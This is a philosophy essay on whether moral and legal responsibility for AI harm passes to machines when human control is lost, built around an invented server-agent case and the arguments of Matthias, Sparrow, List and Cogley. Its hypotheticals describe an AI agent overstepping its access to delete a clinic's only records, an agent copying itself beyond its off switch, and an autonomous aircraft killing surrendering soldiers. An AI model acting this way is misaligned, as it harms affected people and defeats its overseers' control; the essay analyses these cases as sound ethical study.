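# Does responsibility for harm caused by AI pass from humans to the machine when human control is lost?

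## The question and the terms it needs

Moral philosophy and law both address who is responsible when an artificial intelligence does harm. For ordinary machines, people mostly agree that the manufacturer is responsible for harm caused by a defect and the operator for most other harm. AI agents make this division of responsibility harder to apply. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, with little or no human approval along the way. As Reed, Austria and colleagues explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the user sets the goal and the agent works out the means, which may include calling on other programs or making payments. Some philosophers conclude that when such a system does harm that no human could foresee or stop, its makers and users are no longer responsible. Others think they still are. A few think the machine itself can become responsible, but many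 more deny this.

### The server case

One invented example can illustrate most of the argument. A firm deploys an AI agent to maintain its servers. The agent has the passwords it needs and a standing goal to keep the machines running and stop the disks from filling up. One night it follows a network connection into a clinic's storage, classifies the patient records there, which have no backup, as stale copies and deletes them. No one at the firm told the agent to do this or expected it to.

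In the supervised version of the case, each deletion appears on an engineer's screen before it runs, and she has a minute to cancel it, but she is reading something else.

In the unsupervised version, the firm has removed the approval screen, knowing that it will then be unable to stop a bad deletion in time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an ordinary reason for doing this with the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every message, she is making every decision herself and might as well not have an agent. But if she only checks the general pattern occasionally, she may see a harm only after it has happened. The paper proposes that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask. A firm that had done this could better defend its decision than one that had only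 removed the screen.

In the out-of-reach version, the agent has been running for months on machines nobody can shut down when it finds the clinic. This can happen in several ways. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions an owner who dies while the agent keeps running, and owners who hide their control behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks.

In each version, the developer is the company that built the agent, the deployer is the firm that put it to use, and the operator is the engineer on shift. Where the difference does not matter, "operators" can refer to all three.

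### Two claims and four answers

The disputed claim, called the shift claim here, has two halves. The human half is that people stop being responsible for what a system does once they lose control of it. The machine half is that the machine then becomes responsible. The two are easy to confuse because "responsibility passes to the machine" sounds like a single event.

But either half can be true without the other. If a machine can no more be responsible than a flood can, it might still be unfair to hold the firm responsible for the out-of-reach deletion. The human half would then be true and the machine half false. If the agent is a full moral agent, the firm might still be responsible, as a gang boss is for a murder that a willing gunman carries out. So there are four possible answers to who is responsible for the clinic's loss: humans only, the machine only (the full shift claim), both,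 or no one.

Much of the literature assumes from the start that machines cannot be responsible. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, treat AI systems as neither legal persons nor moral agents. They consider it illegitimate to talk of transferring responsibility to these systems, and think a company could use such talk to avoid its own duties. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, also holds that only humans can be responsible, but openly presents this as a working assumption. That is reasonable in a paper about humans, but it doesn't show that machines cannot be responsible. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, argue that the usual requirements of control and knowledge do not in principle rule out a responsible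 AI. If they are right, anyone who wants to exclude machines permanently needs another argument.

### What "responsible" can mean

The answer depends on what "responsible" means. In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the story of a drunken sea captain to distinguish several senses of the word. Karin Boxer discusses the story in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, a duty that came with his job (role responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). He said the winter storms were responsible, and in the causal sense a storm can be. The doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane and had the capacities of a normal adult. The courts found him responsible for negligence and for the loss of life and property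 (liability). Hart also called him morally responsible for the deaths, which he classed as a moral kind of liability.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a careful scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of toxin, killing her colleagues. She is a cause of their deaths, but hardly anyone would condemn her. In every version of the server case, both the agent and the firm that switched it on are causes of the clinic's loss. If the shift claim were about causes, it would be trivially true that the machine is responsible and plainly false that the humans no longer are.

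Liability, meaning an obligation to pay, repair or undergo a penalty, can also exist without blame. An employer may have to pay for damage a careless employee caused, even if the employer chose and trained that employee well. A legislature could similarly make the firm pay for the clinic's records without anyone first having to establish whether the firm had behaved badly.

Hart's moral liability covers two things that later writers separate. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, does it with a damaged car. A man drives into his neighbour's parked car. The neighbour is entitled to an explanation, and could criticise him for walking off with a shrug. That is answerability: others may rightly demand reasons and an account. Perhaps the steering failed although he maintained the car conscientiously, or perhaps he swerved to miss a child. Then he has answered, and nobody should blame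 him. If he simply was not paying attention he is blameworthy as well, a fair target for resentment or punishment. Had an unforeseeable fit left him unconscious at the wheel, Duff thinks, he could deny responsibility altogether, because he was not acting at all. (Duff's own word for the stage after answerability is "liability", which covers blame and conviction together.)

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, considers answering for one's conduct more basic than facing blame or other consequences for it. On this view, to be responsible is first of all to be able to explain oneself as a rational being, by offering a justification or an excuse, even a poor one. Gardner thinks Hart got this wrong and gave too much weight to the consequences.

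The distinction matters for the human half of the shift claim because a firm might be free of blame for what its agent did in the out-of-reach version and still owe the clinic an explanation of why it deployed the agent. Someone who says the firm is "not responsible" may be denying only that it is to blame, and someone who says it is responsible may mean only that it owes an explanation, so they don't necessarily disagree. For the machine half, the most important sense is capacity, since nobody can blame or question a thing that lacks the abilities blame and questioning presuppose.

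### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility. A person must have suitable control over what they are held responsible for (the control condition), and they must have known, or should have known, the relevant facts and risks (the knowledge condition). Duff illustrates both with a visitor who breaks a valuable vase in someone's hall. The visitor is not to blame if a child ran into him and knocked him into the vase, because he lacked control. He is also not to blame if he opened a door without knowing that the owner had just put the vase behind it.

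Philosophers disagree about what counts as suitable control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say it is guidance control, which requires the act to come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons.

The knowledge condition is more complicated than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button he takes to be a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. John's ignorance excuses him unless it is his own fault, for example because he never read the warning sign above the button. Philosophers disagree about how much he would have had to foresee to be responsible. Some require a belief that this kind of injury might follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt.

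In the server case, nobody at the firm could have predicted that the agent would find this clinic and delete these records. It is much easier to predict that an unsupervised agent with the power to delete would eventually delete something it should not. The firm therefore has an excuse if responsibility requires being able to foresee the specific harm, but probably not if it only requires being able to foresee that kind of harm.

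Excuses of this sort can also stop being acceptable as a technology becomes familiar. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), describes a programmer who released a worm, a self-copying program, onto the early internet and found that it spread far faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but no one would accept the excuse today.

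For systems that learn, both conditions seem to fail together. Matthias (2004) explains why in *The responsibility gap*, the paper that named the problem. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that lists what it will do in normal operation, and because the operator can predict the machine, she can control it. A learning machine changes its own rules in use. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, because the elevator had altered its settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not remove the problem entirely, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

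An agent that runs on a language model can cause the same problem without rewriting itself, because it chooses its own means to the goal. What people do know about it is also divided between developers and users. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how anyone will use them, while users know the use and may never hear about the failure modes. In the server case, the developer might have known that its agents sometimes misjudge which files are obsolete, and the firm might have known that its network connected to a clinic's, but neither knew both facts.

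The word "seem" is needed because both failures concern the moment of the harm. When the firm switched the agent on, it had full control and knew roughly what sort of thing it was switching on. A drunk driver can't steer properly either, but we don't excuse him, because he chose to drink and then drive. How closely deploying an AI agent resembles that choice is one of the main points of disagreement.

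### Three things called loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions of "loss of control" and found no common one. A US Senate bill applies the term to an AI system that deviates from rules its operators have set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, reserves it for systems that are outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for that. In July *The Times* reported that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. That falls well within the Senate bill's definition, but a break-in alone does not show that there was no clear path to regaining control, as the report's definition requires.

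For questions of responsibility it helps more to ask how the control came to be missing.

Sometimes humans could never have controlled the act. Coeckelbergh's example is an automated missile defence, which armed forces use because no human could react fast enough. Likewise, if the firm's agent deletes a million files in a second, an engineer at a screen cannot react in time to stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection to the phrase "loss of control": people cannot lose control they never had. If that is right, responsibility does not pass from the operators to the machine in such cases, because the operators either had it from the start, on some basis other than control, or never had it.

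Sometimes people give control away, as the firm does in the unsupervised version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that loss of control could result from deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems, as well as from systems that undermine control. The human half of the shift claim looks weakest when people give control away, because they usually can't use a loss of control they chose as an excuse.

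Sometimes a firm keeps a working off switch and takes precautions, but the agent gets round them and copies itself somewhere the switch does not reach. If the precautions were sensible, the firm has a much better excuse than if it had put the agent on those machines on purpose. The two cases would look identical to the clinic, so judging the firm requires knowing how the agent got there as well as what harm it did.

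It also matters whose control we mean. Chin and colleagues argue that control is relative to whoever holds it and that it comes in levels. The clinic never had any control over the agent, the firm may have lost its control, and the company that hosts the machines might still be able to cut the power, if anyone could find that company.

In philosophy, "moral status" usually means whether a being matters for its own sake, but in the dispute over the shift claim it means whether a harm is a wrong, an accident or a misfortune. The patients lose the same records whether an employee deletes them out of spite, a technician deletes them through a slip that no reasonable care would have prevented, or a flood destroys them. Only the first is a wrong to the patients. The second is an accident, and the third is a misfortune.

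## The view that human responsibility ends where control ends

People who argue that humans lose responsibility when they lose control usually start from one of two papers. Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that when a weapon chooses its own targets, it is unfair to hold anyone else responsible for the choice. They reach nearly the same conclusion for different reasons, and Sparrow's reasons undermine Matthias's.

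### Machines that change their own rules

Matthias's argument has five steps.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operating manual passes it from the manufacturer to the user.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so no manual can list what it will do.
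4. Therefore neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict it.
5. So the machine does some things over which neither of them has enough control to be responsible.

The first step treats the knowledge condition as part of the control condition, which is why "lack of control" in this literature often means only that nobody could have predicted what happened. The second step applies even to things without printed instructions, such as candles, because common knowledge of how they behave serves as the manual. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

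Matthias describes two versions of an accident on Mars. In the first, a NASA technician steers a vehicle from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible. Society treats such losses as accidents and shares the cost through taxes and insurance. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how hard each crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. This vehicle falls into a hole too. This time the technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that his method was sound, that he coded it correctly, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

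It is not obvious what learning adds to the vehicle example. Nobody is responsible for losing the first vehicle, which doesn't learn, because the technician did her best in bad conditions. In both versions, the loss falls only on the agency that took the risk. The adaptive elevator is a better example because the stranded executive has a complaint against somebody. Matthias says the manufacturer might even be able to prove mathematically that the elevator will eventually settle into the best possible pattern, and still be unable to predict what it will do on a particular afternoon.

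He adds in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but sets this aside as a different point. The point is separate, but it is also a large exception, because a manufacturer who hid the danger is to blame for something, even if not for what happened on the 34th floor.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from "nobody could predict this failure" to "nobody had enough control". Matthias considers the reply that people can at least predict such machines statistically. He argues that this doesn't help decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance doesn't guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for statistical risks. A driver with worn tyres doesn't know whether one will burst today. If she had to foresee the particular burst to be responsible, hardly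 anyone would be responsible for a road accident.

Matthias's partial answer is that we cannot do without these machines. If there is no acceptable alternative, the decision to use one is hardly a free choice to take a risk. This is plausible for another of his examples, a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, though this meant more false alarms, and he thinks they could do no better. The answer is much less plausible for his robot dog, because we can do without a toy that learns. He imagines an advanced version of Sony's AIBO that learns to gallop to save its battery and then runs into a small child.

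Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that the manufacturer can be neither morally responsible nor liable. The conclusion about liability doesn't follow, because liability doesn't require blame. His own first Mars story includes an arrangement for paying when nobody is responsible.

His account of how programmers lose control is more careful than the five steps suggest, because it describes a gradual loss. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct all of it, but someone who trains a neural network, a program whose knowledge is stored in numerical weights, can only test it from outside. If the network keeps learning in use, even the test results go out of date. An autonomous agent acts where its maker can't see it, so she may hear of a fault long after it happened. An agent built on a language model is just as hard to inspect and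 observe, even if its weights never change after release.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to such agents, reasoning that developers, deployers and users all lack complete control over them. That premise is true but too weak, because employers also lack complete control over employees, as do drivers over cars on ice, and both can still be responsible for harm. Matthias's argument requires the harder showing that people lack *enough* control to be responsible.

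### The aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft understands the situation and acts for reasons, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it meant to frighten other soldiers or avenge robots the enemy had destroyed. Sparrow adds that these are the reasons an observer would see, and that the machine might only be weighing battlefield factors in a complex way. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

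He thinks it is fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. If they told the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from its surroundings can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Holding them responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

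The remaining candidate is the commanding officer, whom the armed forces would prefer to hold responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells may land off target, and she is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons of his day, including cruise missiles. He thinks the same may be true of future weapons, if their autonomy means only that nobody can always predict what they will do.

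But he thinks autonomy means more than unpredictability. Armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than shells do. If autonomy were only unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be less accurate, and it would be strange to advertise it as smart. In his view, these weapons are special because they choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence the choice but don't determine it, so at some point it stops being fair to hold her responsible for what the machine chose.

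This is a problem for Matthias. His elevator is hard to predict, but nothing in the example shows that it makes choices in the sense that concerns Sparrow. The artillery comparison implies that whoever uses a machine that is merely unpredictable remains responsible for what it does.

Sparrow's treatment of the officer rests on a general principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be held responsible for its actions. An autonomous agent's actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, so they belong to it alone. The principle also implies that if we hold someone else responsible for an act, we must think the agent did not act autonomously.

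Sparrow denies that responsibility passes to the aircraft at this point, because he thinks nobody can punish a machine in the relevant sense. That leaves nobody responsible for the deaths, since he also excuses the programmers and the officer. He believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for them, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Matthias also denies that humans are responsible where they lack control, and he never argues that the machine is to blame. He does attribute the errors of learning machines to the machines themselves and not to their designers or operators, but he says the responsibility gap concerns only the human side. Of the four possible answers to who is responsible, both accounts therefore give the answer that no one is.

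Some opponents think this answer invites abuse. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military ethics, warns that leaders may use a machine's outputs as "moral insulation" and stop seeing the violence they order as their own. The danger is real, and the objection applies more to Matthias, who thinks we will go on using the machines regardless, than to Sparrow, who tells leaders not to deploy them. But the argument might still be sound even if some generals would welcome it as an excuse.

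### Does "autonomous" keep one meaning?

Sparrow's principle is most convincing for what he calls a fully autonomous agent, one that has in some sense chosen its own ends by reasoning from its own experience. But he expects even very advanced machines to fall in a "grey area" between systems whose behaviour is determined and full moral agents. So the principle, as he defends it, doesn't cover the machines he applies it to.

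His comparison with parents has the same defect. We don't blame parents when their grown daughter robs a bank, largely because she is an adult who can take the blame herself. If a five-year-old sets fire to a shed, we do ask whether the parents were supervising the child.

People use "autonomous" in at least three senses. A cruise missile is autonomous in the sense that nobody steers it once it is in the air. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, uses a more demanding definition from a paper by Jain, under which a robot is strongly autonomous if it can act for reasons internal to it and in the light of its own experience. In the most demanding sense, an agent has also chosen its ends. Sparrow's defence of his principle relies on this third sense, and an engineer can show that a weapon is autonomous in either of the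 weaker senses without showing that it chose its ends.

Sparrow later conceded part of this. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he defined an autonomous weapon more modestly, as one that picks its targets without human oversight and is complex enough to leave some uncertainty about whom it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. He suspected that his earlier argument about responsibility depended on a richer notion of autonomy than this. He wrote that at least some of the weapons then being designed would probably have no agency at all, and that we should arguably think of them as transmitting the intentions of whoever commands their use.

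The principle is too strong even for full agents. Schieman objects in *The Soldier's Share* that if it were true, no soldier would ever have acted autonomously in war, because soldiers pursue the ends of a political community and share responsibility with the commanders who direct them. Sparrow partly concedes this. In a note he calls the principle an oversimplification, since others may be responsible for the circumstances in which an agent acts, or for helping it. He still insists that the agent is the author of its own act, and that this prevents others from being responsible for the act itself. Anyone who thinks one person's responsibility need not reduce another's will reject that too.

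*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) rejects the idea of an in-between agent, arguing that the capacity to answer to norms is all or nothing and that systems built on optimisation lack it. On this view, the responsibility gap is a "mirage" that arises from crediting a machine with partial agency, and all the responsibility stays with humans. Even if these systems do lack that capacity, it doesn't follow that any human is responsible. A flood lacks it too, and we don't conclude that somebody is to blame for every flood. Whether the humans are responsible depends on what they knew and controlled.

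In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible when they saw the AI as a main cause of the harm. So ordinary people don't seem to assume that when a machine causes harm, no one else helped cause it. But this is weak evidence against Sparrow, because his argument is not about causal responsibility. The developers in the scenarios had also either ignored evaluation results for the sake of profit or not carried out any evaluations, and Sparrow would blame negligent developers too.

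### Child soldiers

Sparrow needs an example of someone who cannot be responsible for their choices, but whose choices still relieve the people who sent them of responsibility. He uses child soldiers. Children below a certain age don't understand the full moral significance of killing, so they are not responsible for it. But they do make decisions, and their commanders don't control them, because a child could always choose to do something else. Commanders lack this control even though sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular person than dropping a bomb from a great height. When child armies kill civilians, Sparrow says, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

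But courts do convict adults who recruit child soldiers. In 2007, a court for Sierra Leone found three rebel leaders guilty of recruiting and using child soldiers, which Human Rights Watch (2007) described as the first such convictions by a UN-backed tribunal. In 2012, the International Criminal Court (ICC) found the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty of enlisting and conscripting children under 15 and using them in hostilities.

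Sparrow can accept Lubanga's conviction and every other conviction of this kind. The court convicted Lubanga of recruiting and using the children, not of killings they carried out, and enlisting a child is a crime even if the child never fires a shot. Sparrow himself says that one of the wrongs of using child soldiers is that it gives life-and-death decisions to people who cannot be responsible for them.

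To refute him, we would need to find adults who are guilty of killings by child soldiers. In the ICC's *Ntaganda case* (2021), the appeal judges confirmed the conviction of another Congolese commander, Bosco Ntaganda, on 18 counts, which included murder and, as a separate crime, the conscription of children. One person can evidently be guilty of both. But the list of counts doesn't link the murders to the children, so the case doesn't show that Ntaganda was guilty of killings by child soldiers.

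The court's founding treaty comes closer. Under the text quoted in Ambos's legal commentary, *Article 25 Individual criminal responsibility*, a person can commit a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". An officer who uses a child to murder prisoners can therefore be guilty of the murder himself, even if the child is not criminally responsible. So Sparrow is wrong, at least legally, if he means that nobody is ever responsible for what child soldiers do.

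But the aircraft had no order to kill the prisoners, so it is more like a child whom an officer posts as a guard and who then shoots the prisoners on his own initiative. The officer did not use the child to commit that murder. Here Schieman appeals to command responsibility. Under a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a subordinate's crime doesn't absolve superiors who knew of it, or had information from which they should have concluded it was coming, and failed to do everything feasible to stop it.

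Schieman applies the idea to Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Before the crimes, Green told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that the officers who left him in his post were to blame whatever we think of Green, and might have been negligent even if he had never killed the family.

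Sparrow could use that last point. If the officers would have been negligent even if nobody had died, at least part of their guilt is for leaving Green armed, not for the murders. Schieman thinks command responsibility also makes a commander directly responsible for how her soldiers kill, but Sparrow disputes this for machines. He can say that the killer has a share of the guilt too, which Green bears for his own crimes but a child or a machine cannot bear. This leaves a gap when the killer is a child or a machine, though humans may still bear a great deal of guilt. The claim that nobody is guilty *as the killer* is much weaker than the human half of the shift claim.

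Even this narrower gap is doubtful. When artillery shells go astray, Sparrow holds the officer responsible for the deaths as well as for firing. With child soldiers, he separates responsibility for sending them from responsibility for the deaths, and the only relevant difference is that a child, unlike a shell, makes choices. But it is unclear why a choice should matter so much when the chooser cannot be responsible for it. A dog has wants of its own and may bite when its owner would rather it didn't. If she let it loose knowing it was dangerous, most of us would hold her responsible for the bite as well as for opening the gate. Sparrow's case against the artillery comparison depends on the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target, which he admits must remain somewhat mysterious.

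### The three versions of the server case

In the supervised version, the engineer had a minute to cancel each deletion and wasn't looking. Neither Matthias nor Sparrow gives her much of an excuse, since both object to blaming people for what they could not control. But Sparrow also describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon was wrong. Similarly, if the engineer's screen had labelled the clinic's records "stale copies", she could have read every line and still approved deleting the same records, because she would have had no reason to cancel.

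Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments lead to different conclusions in the unsupervised version. On Matthias's argument, nobody is responsible for this particular deletion because nobody could predict or prevent it. His claim that we cannot do without such machines does little to help the firm, which had an approval screen and somebody to watch it. He allows that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, but paying an engineer is far from impossible. On Sparrow's argument, the firm is probably responsible. The agent worked out its own means, but the firm set its goal of keeping the disks from filling up. Unless the agent's autonomy involves more than unpredictability, switching it on was like firing artillery, and the firm is responsible for the deletion.

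The version in which the agent is out of reach fits Matthias's argument best, because the manual never described what the agent would do and there may be no operator to give it to. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that the rule holding the operator responsible when a machine works as specified cannot apply where there is no human operator. By Sparrow's reasoning, though, being unable to stop the agent now makes no difference by itself, since an officer who orders a shell fired is responsible for it even though nobody can call it back. If the firm put the agent on those machines on purpose, it is in the same position as that officer.

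If an AI agent escapes a firm's control despite sensible precautions, the firm may well have an excuse. It would have the same excuse if the well-maintained brakes on one of its trucks failed. Brakes make no choices, so having this excuse does not show that responsibility has passed to the machine. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) similarly argues that when no rational person could have foreseen the harm a weapon causes, nobody is morally responsible for it, and the case is morally no different from any other unforeseeable malfunction on a battlefield.

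## The view that the machine itself can become responsible

The part of the shift claim about machines combines two ideas, that a machine can be responsible at all and that it becomes responsible when people lose control of it. The second idea is much harder to defend. The same program runs in all three versions of the server case, and the firm can remove the approval screen or lose track of the agent without adding to what the agent understands. If the agent has the capacities to be responsible for the deletion in the out-of-reach version, it also has them in the version where the engineer could have cancelled, and if it lacks them in one version, it lacks them in all three.

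Losing supervision might matter because an agent needs control over its own choices to be responsible, and an engineer who can cancel each deletion limits what the agent can bring about. But removing the engineer only gives the agent more freedom. It doesn't give the agent more understanding, just as letting a dog off its lead doesn't make the dog understand more.

### What a machine would have to be able to do

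Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the least demanding conditions for moral agency. An agent must respond to its surroundings by changing its state (interactivity), be able to change its state without an outside stimulus (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which it does so (adaptability). If it can also do good or evil, it is a moral agent. It is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold, which in software can be a number, and evil if any action violates it. A moral agent doesn't need free will, emotions or mental states, so animals and organisations can be moral agents too.

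The agent in the server case probably meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria for a moral agent, because it reacts to full disks, works at night without prompting, and changes its methods as it learns about the network. If the threshold is "never delete the only copy of somebody else's data", it is an evil agent. But Floridi and Sanders separate being a moral agent from being responsible. They call such an agent accountable, meaning roughly that it is the source of the harm and that people may correct or remove it. Accountability in this sense is weaker than answerability, because nobody has to expect reasons from the agent, and much weaker than blameworthiness. The firm could justify removing the agent just as well by saying that it is dangerous.

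Whether an agent counts as a moral agent also depends on how we describe it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view of an agent with the designer's, and argues that an agent run by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent from the designer's view. Many agents built on language models are hard to classify this way because their weights stay fixed after release, but their notes and the text in their context keep changing what they do. A user therefore sees something that adapts, while its developer sees a fixed function from text to text. It would be odd if the agent's responsibility depended on which description we used.

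Christian List (2021) sets a higher bar, based on what we already expect of companies. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the loss. People who believe in group agency say the law should have held the company itself responsible. List had already argued in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that some organised groups can be responsible over and above their members. In the 2021 paper, he suggests that such groups are already a kind of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic hardware.

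A company or a machine must first be an agent, with something like beliefs and goals, and the ability to act on them. To be responsible, it must also meet three conditions:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge which of its options are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it has the control required to choose between its options.

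A cat has goals but fails the moral agency condition, whereas a well-organised company can meet it through its compliance department and ethics committee. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such a company "conversable" because we can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons back. List doubts that existing AI systems meet the conditions, but sees nothing about electronics that would prevent an AI system from meeting them.

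He also argues that a responsibility gap, where no human is fully responsible for a harm, is no evidence that the machine is responsible, though it may give us a reason to want a responsible machine. When a hurricane causes damage for which humans bear little responsibility, we don't conclude that the hurricane is responsible.

The comparison with companies shows that a responsible agent need not be a single human being, but it is less clear that it shows one could exist without any human beings in it. A company's ethics committee can tell right from wrong because its members could do so before they joined. List replies that responsibility depends on whether the company as a whole can give and respond to reasons, however it does so. That may be a good defence of corporate responsibility. But if a firm replaced its ethics committee with language models, we would have to ask whether the models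 could make moral judgements, and we could not answer that by comparing them with companies.

Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, defends machine blameworthiness more directly. He returns to Sparrow's aircraft and supposes that it bombed the surrendering soldiers because another unit had recently pretended to surrender and then attacked. To be blameworthy, such a robot must be sensitive to the moral considerations in its own line of work and respond to criticism. It also needs what Cogley calls "machine guilt", which combines a way of representing that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was with a mechanism that uses this to change how it values such actions in future. It doesn't need to feel pain. It also doesn't need moral abilities outside its own field, so a military robot could be blameworthy for killing prisoners even if it couldn't understand a dispute between neighbours.

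Cogley thinks engineers will have practical reasons to build robots like this, since a robot that works among people will make mistakes and must learn from their reproaches. In his view, we blame people to mark their actions as wrong and to tell them so, in the hope that they will acknowledge it. He concludes that a robot deserves blame if it can do wrong, register the reproach and tell us that it is changing, because blaming it then serves the same purpose.

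Suppose the agent in the server case writes the clinic a moving apology, but its weights don't change and it keeps no note of what happened. The following week it could delete another clinic's records in the same way. The agent can apologize, but it lacks the mechanism of guilt that Cogley requires. An agent that kept a lasting record of what it did and acted on it would come closer to meeting that requirement.

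A spam filter also registers its errors, weights some more heavily than others and adjusts. Cogley can exclude it because it isn't sensitive to moral considerations. But that exclusion depends on the difference between being sensitive to a moral consideration and being sensitive to something that usually accompanies one, and most objections to machine responsibility are about that difference.

People's reactions to robots can't settle whether a machine can be responsible. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told participants that they had lost a game. Afterwards, 65% of them attributed some accountability to Robovie, while none attributed any to a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the participants were attributing accountability to a robot that wasn't acting on its own.

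### Suffering and moral understanding

Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the programmers or the officer responsible for the aircraft's choice, but he doesn't hold the aircraft responsible either. He argues that anything responsible must be a proper target of blame, and therefore of punishment. Punishment requires its target to suffer in a way we find morally compelling, so that if we later discovered that a different aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would feel that we had seriously wronged the one we punished and owed it compensation. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it, but Sparrow finds it hard to imagine that it would suffer from this, and he doubts that any machine ever will. If one did, there would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers, because we would have to care about its death as well.

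In his reply, published in The Gradient, Cogley concedes that strictly speaking there is no punishment without harm, but he asks why we want the harm. If we punish people to educate them, one reason to hurt them may be that humans learn through painful guilt. A robot that could learn the same lesson without pain would give us what we wanted in a morally better way. If we just want to see the offender hurt, Cogley thinks we should question that desire rather than the robot's responsibility.

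This is too quick about retribution. Someone can believe that a war criminal deserves to suffer without enjoying the suffering, and on that view, scrapping a robot that feels nothing does not give it what it deserves. Sparrow's argument is more vulnerable in its step from blame to punishment. A driver who hits his neighbour's parked car through inattention is to blame, whether or not it would be right to punish him. Courts also fine companies, which have no feelings apart from those of the people in them. A defender of Sparrow could say that the shareholders feel the fine, but many of them may have done nothing wrong. Even if blame does require suffering, it is hard to see why answerability should, since we could reasonably demand an explanation from a machine capable of giving one, whether or not it could suffer.

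In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that moral understanding requires feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but experiences nothing. Véliz thinks algorithms function like zombies. She argues that one must know what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it, so an algorithm does not gain that understanding by having "avoid causing pain" on a list of values, with a number for its importance. On her view, a being that feels nothing cannot value anything or act for moral reasons.

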